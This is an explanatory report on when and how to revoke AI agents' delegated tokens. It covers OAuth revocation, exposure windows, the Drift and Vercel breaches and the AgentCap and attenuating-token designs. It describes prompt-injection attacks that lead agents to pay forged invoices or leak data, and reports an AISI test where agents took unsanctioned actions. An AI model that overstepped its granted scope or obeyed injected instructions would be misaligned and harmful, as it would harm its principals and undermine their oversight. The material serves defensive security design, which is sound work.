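# When to revoke an AI agent's delegated authority: scope breach, spending limits, enclave integrity failure and principal signals

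## How an agent's delegated authority works and how it can be ended

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out the steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools such as a search service, a calendar or a payment system. An agent acting for a person or organisation, called the principal, needs part of the principal's authority. An airline, for example, will not hold a seat in a customer's name at the request of an unknown program. The agent usually receives this authority as a delegated token, a digital credential that sets what the agent may do and for how long.

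Sometimes an agent's authority should end before its token expires. The agent may use a tool it isn't allowed to use or reach a spending limit, the protected hardware it runs on may fail its integrity check, or the principal may withdraw consent. Whether the agent then stops depends on the systems that issue and check the token.

Explicit checks on delegated authority matter more for software than for people. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish capability (what a system is technically able to do) from authority (what it has a legitimate right to do). Rules and professional norms keep human delegates within their authority, but an automated system without explicit checks will act up to the limit of what it can do.

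### From consent to a tool call

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) uses the example of a holiday booking to introduce the parts of its design one at a time. It proposes how the parts should fit together but gives no evidence of how they behave under load.

A user in Los Angeles asks a coordinating agent, Atlas, to plan a trip to Paris for two on a budget of 5,000 dollars. She gives her consent through a token, a small signed file that records who granted the authority, which agent holds it, which service it is for and what limits apply, including an expiry date. The software that creates tokens and records their revocation is called the issuer. In this example, the user controls the issuer and signs the first token with her private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check her signature with the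 matching public key.

Atlas delegates the flights to another agent, Skyway, and issues it a narrower token. Skyway may search for flights and place holds on seats up to 1,500 dollars, but may not pay. These limits are the token's scope, meaning the tools, actions and resources it permits. Once the user has picked a flight, Skyway makes a tool call by sending the airline's booking service a request to hold two seats, with the token attached.

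A gateway between the agent and the tool decides whether the call goes through. In this proposal, the booking service does the gateway's job itself. The gateway checks that the token's signature is genuine and that the token has not expired. It can also send Skyway a random string to sign, which stops a thief who has copied the token but does not have Skyway's key. Then it checks the request against the scope and traces the token back through Atlas to the user to make sure that no step widened the limits.

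This design uses revocation both as a routine step between holding and paying and as an emergency stop. When the holds are in place, Atlas shows the user the whole plan. If she approves it, Atlas revokes the hold tokens and issues short-lived ones that permit payment of stated amounts. If she changes her mind about the trip, she revokes the token she gave to Atlas, and any booking service that follows the chain back to the original grant will find it revoked and decline.

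The separate tokens for holding and paying reflect a general rule that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*: the right to read a document does not give an agent the right to send it to anyone.

Many organisations have not yet adopted this arrangement. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures indicating that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. An organisation can't revoke a shared key for just one agent, because cancelling the key cuts off everything that uses it.

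### Two ways to check a token

Most deployed systems build on OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a user give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. The principal logs in at the issuer and consents to a list of scopes. The issuer then sends the agent an access token for its tool calls, often with a longer-lived refresh token that the agent can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A gateway can check an access token in two ways.

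The first is to query the issuer each time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out the procedure as RFC 7662, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The gateway sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection, along with its own credentials, since an open service would let attackers test guessed tokens. The issuer's reply contains a field named "active". If this is true, the reply may also include the scope, the expiry time, an identifier for the principal and the service for which the token is meant. If the token has expired, has been revoked or was never issued by that issuer, "active" is false and the reply should contain nothing else, so that outsiders learn little about the issuer's internal state. The gateway can then block the call, but it cannot tell the agent whether to renew the token or go back to the principal.

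The second way is local verification. The token carries its own contents, typically as a JSON Web Token (JWT), and the issuer signs them. The gateway uses its copy of the issuer's public key to check the signature, reads the expiry time and decides without contacting anyone.

A revoked token can still pass a signature and expiry check until it expires, because revocation changes the issuer's record but not the token the agent presents. In *Ending user sessions with token revocation*, AWS warns customers of its login service Cognito that Cognito's own interfaces reject a revoked token, but any JWT library that checks only signature and expiry still accepts it. A respondent in the thread *api gateway accepting revoked access tokens from header* on Amazon's community forum explains that Amazon's API Gateway does not check every token with Cognito, for performance reasons.

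Some designers knowingly give up revocation because local checks are faster. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes a deliberate choice of local checks for an interface through which programs use supercomputers. It notes that, besides the loss of revocation, a user whose role has changed keeps the old rights until the token expires. The remedy for both problems is a very short token life. Subramanian and Sengupta lean toward online checks. They judge the extra delay acceptable in most cases because networks are widely available, though they also list tokens of about five minutes as an option for designers who want no central service.

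Caching is a compromise between the two. Richer allows a gateway to store the issuer's reply and reuse it until the token expires at the latest. Reusing a stored "true" saves a network request on each call, but a revoked token still works for as long as the gateway relies on that reply. Operators of highly sensitive systems can turn caching off.

### What RFC 7009 does and does not promise

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published as RFC 7009, standardised the request for revoking a token. The client, here the agent's software, sends the token to its issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that client and invalidates it. According to the RFC, the invalidation "takes place immediately", but in practice it may have reached some servers and not others.

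Several limits follow from the details.

- Issuers must support the revocation of refresh tokens. For access tokens, the ones that gateways actually see, support is only a recommendation.
- An issuer that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it supports that at all. In the other direction the standard leaves the choice open, so an agent that loses its access token may still hold a refresh token and obtain a replacement.
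- The issuer returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was invalid already. An operator who submits a garbled token string gets that code too, and the real token stays alive.
- After a success code the client must stop using the token. An honest client will comply. A thief with a copy has no reason to, and Lodderstedt and colleagues do not in general set out to counter token theft.

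The largest gap concerns the gateway. If the gateway queries the issuer about a token's status (introspection), revocation takes effect at the next query. If it verifies tokens locally, Lodderstedt and colleagues leave immediate revocation to a back-end exchange between issuer and gateway, and again offer short-lived tokens as the alternative. No standard covered that exchange in 2013, but later standards for sending revocation events between systems partly address it. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, sets the stricter requirement that revocation take effect immediately, both for tool calls and when an agent looks up which tools it may use.

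According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles single-step delegation well but lacks a mechanism for longer chains of agents. If the user revokes Atlas's token, Skyway's token is not automatically revoked. That requires cascading revocation, which also revokes the tokens that an agent has passed on. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token include a reference to its parent so that the booking service can check every link, though the delay grows with the length of the chain. They also mention a cryptographic accumulator, a published value against which a service can check whether each token in the chain is still valid. This avoids following the references up the chain, but the cryptography is complex to manage.

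### Refusing, suspending, revoking and letting expire

A gateway refuses a call when it blocks that call but leaves the token valid. If Skyway has a $1,500 limit and tries to hold a $1,700 fare, the gateway refuses the request, but a request for a $1,400 fare a second later goes through.

Suspension blocks every call until some condition is met, after which the same token works again. The IETF's *Token Status List* (2024), a draft standard, gives issuers a compact way to publish whether a token is suspended. The issuer assigns each new token a position in a long string of bits, and the bits at that position show the token's current status. A gateway downloads the list periodically and looks up the token's position. Library documentation on docs.rs for an early version of the draft describes three values: valid, revoked and temporarily invalid. A gateway that relies on introspection may be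 unable to tell a suspended token from a permanently invalid one, since both can come back as inactive.

Revocation is final. AWS notes, for example, that if an administrator disables a Cognito account and later enables it again, the old tokens remain invalid. The agent can continue only after re-authorisation, in which the principal approves it again and a new token is issued.

An access token expires without anyone having to decide to end it. The issuer sets the end time when it creates the token, and the token stops working then even if every connection between issuer and gateway has failed. Because the end time is set in advance, expiry doesn't show whether anything went wrong. An agent with a valid refresh token gets another access token and continues.

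### Usage control: permission re-evaluated during use

Revocation assumes that somebody checks again after the first approval, which traditional access control often did not do. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes the usual practice as deciding before granting access, then letting the access continue without further checks. It proposes usage control, in which the system can repeat the decision, continuously or at intervals, for as long as the use lasts, and ends the use if the conditions stop holding. One of its examples is repeatedly checking revocation status during access, which the paper described in 2004 as "rarely implemented".

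The model also differs in that using a resource can change the facts on which permission depends. Park and Sandhu compare two ways of paying for online music by the hour. If a listener has an account, the system can add up her time after the track ends. If she has prepaid credit, the system must deduct it while the music plays, or she will overrun it. An agent with a budget is like the prepaid listener, because each purchase reduces what it may spend next.

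They also separate facts about the user and the resource from surrounding conditions, such as the time of day, the device in use or whether the system is under attack. The state of the hardware an agent runs on fits most naturally among these conditions.

An agent's session may consist of hundreds of short tool calls, so a gateway that queries the issuer on every call comes close to what Park and Sandhu had in mind. Bucci and Lu likewise want the gateway to check authority when the action takes place, and to deny the call if it cannot complete the check, even during a network outage. They accept that one race condition is unavoidable, because a principal may revoke authority just as an action is going through.

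### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the moment authority should have ended and the last moment at which a gateway still accepts the token. It has four parts:

exposure window = detection time + decision time + delivery time + remaining acceptance at the gateway

Detection time runs from when the trigger, the condition that calls for a restriction, occurs until a person or system notices it. Decision time runs from then until the issuer records the revocation. Delivery time is how long notice of the revocation takes to reach the gateway, and remaining acceptance is how long the gateway keeps accepting the token after that. If a gateway verifies tokens locally and receives no notice, the total includes no delivery time, and remaining acceptance lasts from the revocation until the token expires.

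Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute with a token that lasts 60 minutes, the issuer revokes the token at minute 10, and detection and decision are instantaneous. A gateway that only verifies tokens locally will accept this one for another 50 minutes, allowing up to 1,000 more calls. A gateway that polls the issuer for revocations every 60 seconds may have polled just before the revocation, in which case it allows about 20 more calls. Caching introspection replies for 60 seconds gives the same figure. Five-minute tokens with local verification allow up to 100 calls, and a fresh query on every call allows none, apart from any call that has already passed the check.

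Detecting a problem and deciding to revoke access usually take time, and the choice of gateway does not shorten it. If a compromised account goes unnoticed for 15 minutes, the agent makes 300 calls in that time under any of these arrangements. Short-lived tokens do not help either, because the issuer keeps renewing them until it records a revocation.

The gateway may have the evidence itself for two of the four triggers, but it relies on someone else to detect the other two. The hardware trigger involves an enclave and attestation. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine. Attestation is signed evidence of what software and hardware an agent runs on.

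| Trigger | What happens | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope breach | The agent requests a tool, action or resource outside the token's scope | The gateway, which receives both the request and the token |
| Spending limit | The agent's total over a set period reaches the limit | Any component that adds up all the payments: a payment service, the issuer, or a gateway through which every payment passes |
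| Enclave integrity failure | Attestation that passed at the start of a session later fails, expires or earns a lower rating | The party that checks the attestation; the gateway only if it receives the result |
| Principal signal | The principal withdraws, logs out, changes credentials, loses the account or can no longer direct the agent | Usually the principal or the login system; the gateway only through a message or a query |

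## Stolen agent tokens: the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent, to copy customer records from many companies. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with a token one of its employees had given to an AI tool from Context.ai. Both agents had stayed within their authority. The services let the thieves in because the tokens were genuine.

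### Drift: at least twelve days of exposure

Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, answers visitors on other companies' websites. Many of those companies connect it to Salesforce, an online service for customer records. Each company that does so is a principal, and Drift holds that company's token. Salesforce issues and checks the token, so it is both issuer and gateway.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat-intelligence group, is the best-dated account of the misuse. Salesloft's *Trust Center* notices cover the earlier intrusion and the clean-up, and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) gives exact times. Most of Salesloft's notices are undated, but Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates the first to 20 August.

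| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion at Salesloft begins | Salesloft |
| Unknown, by 8 August | The attackers take customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment | Salesloft |
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens on Salesforce data | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | Known use of Drift Email tokens on Google mailboxes | Larsen and colleagues |
| 18 August | Last known use on Salesforce data | Larsen and colleagues |
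| 20 August | Salesloft announces a security issue; Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens | Sophos, Larsen and colleagues |
| 26 August | Salesforce and Google publish warnings | Salesforce, Larsen and colleagues |
| 27 August | Salesloft warns that every Drift connection may be affected | Sophos |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables the Drift app; Google reports that it has revoked the Drift Email tokens | Salesforce, Larsen and colleagues |
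| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Salesloft |

Reports usually say that the Salesloft Drift breach affected more than 700 organisations. The figure comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce wrote that the data of "a small number of customers" may have been accessed. Neither company published a list, and not every affected customer was notified. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that it was affected, but checked its own systems and found one exposed email account.

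The exposure window starts when a token is stolen, because from then on the token should not work for anyone holding the copy. Salesloft has not said when the theft happened. Based on known misuse, the minimum window is 12 days for the Salesforce tokens (8 to 20 August) and about 19 days for the email tokens (9 August to Google's update on 28 August). The maximum for the Salesforce tokens is 151 days, counting from the first day of the intrusion. The actual window was probably much shorter, because Salesloft says the attackers spent March to June in its code repositories and reached the tokens afterwards.

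Most of those 12 days seem to have been detection time, since Salesloft's first notice reports the detection and the revocation on the same day. But Salesforce says its own security teams detected unusual activity and doesn't say when, so part of the delay may have been decision time. The gateway's behaviour after the revocation hardly matters on this scale, because if Salesforce had accepted the tokens for another hour, the window would have grown by about a third of one per cent. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped much, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. The attackers may already have had what they wanted by the time the tokens were revoked, since the last known misuse came two days earlier.

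### What the Drift revocation covered

The revocation of 20 August ended every active access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its marketplace for add-on software. To restore the connection, each company's administrator had to log in and authorise it again. Salesloft posted instructions the same day.

That was probably too early. Salesloft later hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and Salesloft's published summary of Mandiant's findings dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. So for about a week after the revocation, companies could give new tokens to a service that the intruders may still have been able to enter. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports any theft of these new tokens.

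Salesforce had already revoked the tokens, and at 04:09 UTC on 28 August it closed this route by disabling the Drift app altogether. An administrator can replace a revoked token within minutes, but nobody can connect a disabled app until Salesforce lifts the block. But the measure was blunt. Later that day Salesforce also disabled Salesloft's other products, although Salesloft had found no sign of misuse there, and customers went almost ten days without records passing between the two systems. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company also disabled the Klue Battlecards app in June 2026 after unusual activity.

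Some of the access was outside Salesforce's control. Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them, but had to withdraw this a week later. Google revoked the email tokens. Other customers had connected Drift to another service through an API key, a fixed secret that the customer creates in that service and copies into Drift. Salesloft could not cancel those keys, so it asked customers to do it themselves, service by service, and each key stayed usable until the customer cancelled it.

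The stolen records could also contain passwords, because people paste them into support tickets. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers searched the data for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services, and stealing these was probably the main purpose of the campaign. Revoking Drift's token has no effect on a password that an attacker has already read, so Google told customers to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace each one they found. Whatfix, one of the affected companies, revoked the Drift tokens on its own side, removed the app, audited the data that the attackers had accessed and began reviewing and rotating its keys, according to its *Customer Security Notification*.

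### Vercel: a window without an end date

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let that grant take effect in its Google Workspace, the company's email and document system. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, but the employee had in effect delegated the company's authority to it through a token issued by Google.

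Vercel (2026) explains in its bulletin how the attacker moved from Context.ai into Vercel's systems, but does not say when the attacker first got in, when Vercel noticed or when the access ended. Other accounts supply some of the dates. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* covers the likely origin, TrendAI reconstructed a timeline, and TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* reports an attempt to sell the data.

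| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware steals login details from a Context.ai employee | Hudson Rock |
| March, day unknown | An intruder in Context.ai's cloud environment takes users' tokens | Context.ai |
| March, day unknown | Context.ai detects the intrusion, informs one customer and closes the environment | Context.ai |
| March, by reconstruction | First use of the token on the Vercel employee's Google account | TrendAI |
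| 18 April | Somebody offers the archive for sale | TechRadar |
| 19 April | Vercel publishes its bulletin; Context.ai recognises the token theft and warns its users | Vercel, Context.ai |
| Unknown | The token stops working | none |

The date of first use is less certain than TrendAI's "confirmed" label suggests. TrendAI cites both companies' bulletins among its evidence, but neither bulletin gives that date.

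Verik Editorial's *The Revocation Horizon* puts the time between the credential's compromise and its revocation at two months. It counts from the malware infection in February to the disclosure on 19 April, but neither date marks the right event. The infection exposed a Context.ai employee's credentials, and the Vercel employee's token was not taken from Context.ai's cloud environment until March, according to Context.ai. The disclosure date doesn't establish when the token was revoked. If the token still worked on 19 April, it had been exposed for 19 to 49 days by then, depending on when in March it was stolen. Vercel or Google may have revoked it earlier, which would shorten the window. To last a full two months, the token would have had to work until at least the beginning of May, and nobody has produced evidence that it did.

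The only indication of how the access ended is second-hand. Borecraft (2026) reported on a status page dated 23 April that Google had deleted the account behind Context.ai's grant. Google had also removed a Context.ai browser extension from its store on 27 March (The Hacker News, 2026), but that would not have revoked the token in question because the extension used a separate grant with a different identifier.

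Closing Context.ai's environment did not revoke the employee's token. A service that shuts down its servers destroys its own copy of each token, but Google keeps accepting any other copy until somebody revokes the grant. The employee's token was still valid after Context.ai discontinued the product, even though no legitimate agent could have used it from that day on.

By the time Vercel disclosed the breach, revoking the stolen token would not have been enough, because the attacker had already used it to take over the employee's Google account. From there, the attacker got into the employee's Vercel account and read customers' environment variables, which hold settings such as database passwords. Vercel encrypts the variables that customers mark as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had accessed their values. Customers had to replace the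 passwords and other secrets stored in the remaining variables themselves. Vercel warned them that deleting a project or their whole account would not remove the risk, because the stolen passwords would still work. It also advised all Google Workspace administrators to check for the Context.ai app, which had hundreds of users across many organisations.

### Would any of the four triggers have fired?

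A scope check would not have flagged the Drift attack, because the token allowed Drift to read Salesforce records and the attackers used it to do the same. At Vercel, "Allow All" had left very little outside the token's scope, and the attackers carried out the later steps through the employee's own accounts, where the token's limits no longer applied. Narrower tokens would have let scope checks catch more of the misuse. If Drift's token had covered only the records of people it was chatting with, a gateway could have refused the bulk exports on 8 August. Salesloft has not said whether Drift could have worked with such limited access.

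The spending limit would not have been triggered either, since the thieves are not known to have bought anything with the tokens. A limit on the running total of records retrieved might have worked. One of the sample queries that Larsen and colleagues published requests up to 10,000 support cases at a time, so a daily cap of 5,000 would have stopped it on its first run. The right cap is hard to choose because Drift's normal traffic isn't public, and administrators would soon switch off a limit that blocked ordinary synchronisation.

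The attackers copied the tokens out of Drift's environment and used them from machines elsewhere, which an integrity check on the agent's hardware would not have examined. Drift's servers could have kept passing attestation, because copying stored data need not alter a server's software.

Checking the machine that presents the token is more promising. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of network addresses, and that they should treat successful logins from any other address as suspect. If Salesforce had enforced such a list, it would have refused the calls from unlisted addresses on 8 August, 12 days before the revocation. But the attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment, and calls sent from there might have passed.

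Binding the token to a secret key, as Subramanian and Sengupta propose, raises the same problem. According to the Mandiant summary, the Drift attackers also took other secrets from the environment, so a key stored beside the tokens would probably have been stolen too. The key has to be kept in hardware that prevents it from being extracted, and tying the token to an attested machine extends this protection.

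The remaining trigger, a signal from the principal, depends on the principal knowing about the theft. Drift's customers were first notified on 20 August, the day of the revocation, so they could not have signalled sooner. Users of Drift Email had a public warning on 27 August, at most a day before Google acted. The Vercel employee may have had no warning before April, since Context.ai had informed only one customer in March and did not recognise the token theft until 19 April.

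Context.ai knew in March that an intruder had been in the environment where it kept its users' tokens, and it was closing the product anyway. The revocation request that Lodderstedt and colleagues standardised is meant for cases like this. If Context.ai, or the outside service that handled its connections, had sent one for every token when the product closed, the stolen copies would have stopped working even if no one knew they existed. Such a request comes from the agent's operator, not the principal, and none of the four triggers covers it.

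## Scope breach: checking each tool call against the token

A gateway that checks scope can refuse only calls that the token does not permit, so it would have missed the Drift thefts. Two designs from 2026 specify permitted calls in much more detail than ordinary OAuth scopes do. AgentCap issues a new token for each approved request. Attenuating Authorization Tokens limit the values an agent can pass to a tool, such as a file name or an amount, and let the agent give narrower tokens to other agents.

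### Three kinds of scope breach

Suppose a firm asks an agent to pay this month's bills. The agent's token permits it to read invoices and customer records, send email and make payments of up to 500 dollars each.

If the agent tries to delete an invoice, the call is out of scope because the token does not list deletion. The gateway can compare the request with the token and refuse the call.

An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to an outside address. The gateway can catch this breach only if it has a record of the agent's earlier calls in the session and a rule against this combination of calls.

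The agent makes an unintended call if it pays 400 dollars to an account number it found in a forged invoice. The token permits the payment and no combination rule applies, but the firm never meant to pay that account. This is the hardest breach to catch, because the gateway can check the request but not the firm's intent. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security test. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for the test.

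An agent may make any of these calls because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them. It may also have misread the task or invented an argument. The cause is rarely clear from a single request.

### AgentCap: a new token for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) treats every call that the model proposes as an untrusted request. The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. AgentCap adds a wrapper that sends each proposed call to a policy engine, which acts as the issuer. If the engine approves the call, it signs a token, and a separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

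The token has 13 fields. The right-hand column shows what they would contain under the sample banking policy for sending money.

| Field | Content for a payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | A value unique to this token |
| Agent | The agent that made the request |
| Session | The session in which it made the request |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | The bank account's transfers |
| Declared intent | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
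| Trust score at issue | 0.8 or higher |
| Issue time | The time of approval |
| Expiry | 30 seconds later |
| Call budget | One call |
| Prerequisites | A valid token for reading the balance |
| Exclusion groups | Financial writes |
| Audit reference | A pointer to the log entry for the decision |

The policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, which would cut it off from all tools.
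- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
- The declared intent is on the list for that tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The model supplies the declared intent, so a hijacked agent can falsely declare that it is paying a bill. The field prevents the agent from obtaining a token for one purpose and using it for another, but it does not prove that the stated purpose is the real one.

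The gateway checks the token's signature. It also checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that it has calls left. The agent presenting the token must be the one named in it, and the action and resource in the token must match the request. To check revocation and remaining calls, the gateway needs a current record.

Because these tokens expire so quickly, revocation mostly means that the policy engine stops issuing new ones. If a payment token should have been revoked just after issue, the damage is limited to one payment within 30 seconds. The agent no longer holds the usual long-lived token, so information that its authority should end must reach the policy engine quickly.

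### Combinations and suspicious arguments

AgentCap's policy sorts permissions into groups and lists which groups an agent may not hold in the same session. An agent with a token for sensitive customer data, for example, could not also get one for outside communication. Because the policy states these rules explicitly, a program can check them before anyone deploys the agent. Suresh and Gao checked a customer-service policy with eight permissions this way. The program classified all 28 possible pairs of permissions, six of which the policy prohibited, and found no way for an agent to hold sensitive data and an outside channel at once. It also found that no agent could delete a customer, because the prerequisites for deletion conflicted with the exclusion rules.

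Rules about which tokens an agent can hold at the same time may leave a gap. An agent that has read a customer file keeps the contents in its working context after the reading token expires. If the policy engine counts only live tokens, the agent could wait 30 seconds and then request permission to send email. A stricter rule would depend on what the agent has already read in the session.

AgentCap also catches some unintended calls by checking where an argument came from. Whoever writes the policy marks certain arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and labels sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, or untrusted, such as free text from a retrieved document. AgentCap records which values came from which source and rejects a sensitive argument that appears only in untrusted material. In the forged-invoice example, it would refuse the payment if the account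 number appeared only in the invoice, but allow it if the user had typed the same number. The check doesn't examine the model's reasoning, and it can't help when the user's own instruction is vague or mistaken.

### How well AgentCap worked

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 cases in which an attacker interferes. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with attacks, and they added 51 without. They ran two models on the same tasks with and without AgentCap, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before the runs.

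| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Drop in completed clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | 73.61% and 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0.00% | 75.68% and 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | 74.10% and 62.24% | 11.7 points |
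| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0.00% | 72.96% and 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The reduction in successful attacks is large in all four settings. The zeros call for some caution because Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and used existing attacks. An attacker who knew the policy could look for arguments it does not cover. The people who wrote the policies also knew the tasks in advance, which many firms would not. A policy for an assistant that staff can ask to do anything would probably refuse more legitimate calls or let more attacks through.

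Even when tasks were known, the agents completed fewer of those that contained no attack. The drop was larger with Progent, an earlier system in which the model itself generates the policies for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo under attack, Progent completed 59.64% of users' tasks, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only argument values predicted from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

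Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. In some, the attacker wanted a misleading text reply, so there was no tool call for a gateway to check. In others, the policy's author had not marked the relevant argument as sensitive or had left an untrusted field unlabelled.

Suresh and Gao ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of scope from that of expiry and call limits. They included three malicious calls in a workflow, and AgentCap blocked all three while completing the legitimate work. With ordinary session-wide authority, all three went through. A version with only an expiry time and a call limit allowed eight calls before it ran out. The median time to verify a token was about 80 microseconds, fast enough to check every call.

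### Narrower tokens without contacting the issuer

In the holiday example, Atlas gave Skyway a narrower token than its own. AgentCap allows an agent to delegate a token within the same session under these rules, where the prime marks the new token:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

At each delegation step, the action a and resource r stay the same. The call budget b can stay the same or shrink, the expiry time e can stay the same or move earlier, and the number of further delegations allowed, d, must fall.

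Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a format that can also narrow the tools and their arguments. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and its author works at Tenuo, which supplies the reference implementation. "Attenuating" here means that a token can lose authority as agents pass it on but cannot gain any. If C stands for the set of calls a token permits, the rule is:

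C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

An issuer can limit a tool's argument using an exact value, a numeric range, or a list of allowed or excluded values, and can combine these limits. Once a token limits any argument of a tool, the gateway must reject any call to that tool that includes an argument the token doesn't mention or omits one it does. If unlisted arguments were allowed, an agent could use the permitted file name but add an argument that sends the file elsewhere. An issuer who wants to leave an argument unrestricted must say so explicitly.

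Niyikiza gives an example with two tokens. The issuer creates the first, which permits an agent to read the third-quarter or fourth-quarter report and to search an index without restrictions. It lasts 60 minutes. Two minutes later the agent derives a narrower token for a second agent, as follows:

1. It chooses tools from those in its own token. Here it keeps file reading and drops the search.
2. It tightens the limits on the arguments, so that the second agent may read only the third-quarter report.
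3. It sets an expiry time no later than its own. The new token lasts 30 minutes.
4. It raises the delegation count by one, within the maximum set by the issuer.
5. It adds the second agent's public key and a hash of its own token. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
6. It signs the result with its own private key.

The second agent presents both tokens when it calls the tool, with a freshly signed statement that names the tool and the arguments. The gateway checks each signature in turn, starting from the issuer's public key, and checks that no step widened the authority. It then compares the call with the last token. If the second agent tries to derive a token for the fourth-quarter report, the gateway will reject the chain even if the signature is genuine.

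This all happens offline, meaning neither agent contacts the issuer after the first token. OAuth's standard way to exchange a token for a narrower one requires a request to the issuer at every step. Offline derivation avoids the delay of those requests and lets a chain of agents keep working when the issuer is down. It also suits agents that work across several organisations or with an unreliable connection.

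The rule against widening doesn't ensure that a narrower token serves the principal. Suppose a planning agent may pay any of 20 suppliers, and an attacker controls one of them. If the attacker hijacks the agent, the agent can derive a valid token for paying only that supplier. Niyikiza gives this problem as one reason to limit the length of chains. He also notes that the format doesn't control the order or number of permitted calls. By itself, the format can't detect a forbidden combination of calls or stop an agent with a limit of 500 dollars per payment from making ten payments of 499 dollars. Preventing the repeated payments requires a running total, which belongs with spending limits.

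### What offline derivation costs at revocation

The issuer never sees the tokens that agents derive, so it has no record of them to mark as revoked. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and describes the inability to revoke tokens as inherent in offline verification. He relies on expiry instead, recommending that the final token in a chain be valid only for as long as one tool call should take, and the first for the whole task but no longer.

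Suppose the principal withdraws ten minutes after the issuer creates the first token in Niyikiza's example. The second agent's token expires at minute 32, so it can keep reading the report for 22 minutes. The first agent can continue for 50 minutes and can derive new tokens for other agents during that time. An agent's exposure window depends on the longest-lived token it holds, so shortening the last token to one minute would do little to stop an agent higher in the chain.

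*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) accepts a similar compromise in another design for passing narrower tokens between agents, preferring tokens that last under an hour to a revocation system. An agent's published identity document may point to a list of revoked credentials, but no reference implementation checks that list. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attacks, including 100 attempts to use a tool that the agent had not been given. The tests did not cover valid tokens that should no longer work.

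Tokens derived offline can still be revoked. The second agent has to present the whole chain, including the identifier of every token above its own, so a gateway with a list of revoked identifiers can reject the chain if any link is on the list. Revoking one token therefore blocks every token derived from it (cascading revocation), even though the issuer never knew the derived tokens existed. AgentCap's gateway checks every link this way, and Niyikiza suggests that a companion document could define a similar procedure. The gateway must receive the list before it can enforce a revocation, so the exposure window again includes delivery time.

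For payments and other irreversible calls, this burden may be smaller than it looks. Niyikiza requires the gateway to keep a record of the signed statements it has already accepted, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. If several gateways accept the same tokens, they may need to share that record. An operator who already keeps one could store a list of revoked tokens alongside it and use fully offline checks only for harmless reads.

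Stopping only the agent at the end of a chain is harder, because it requires knowing the identifier of that agent's token, and perhaps only the agent that derived the token knows it. If that agent has failed or come under an attacker's control, the principal may have to revoke a token higher up the chain, which also stops other agents that were working properly.

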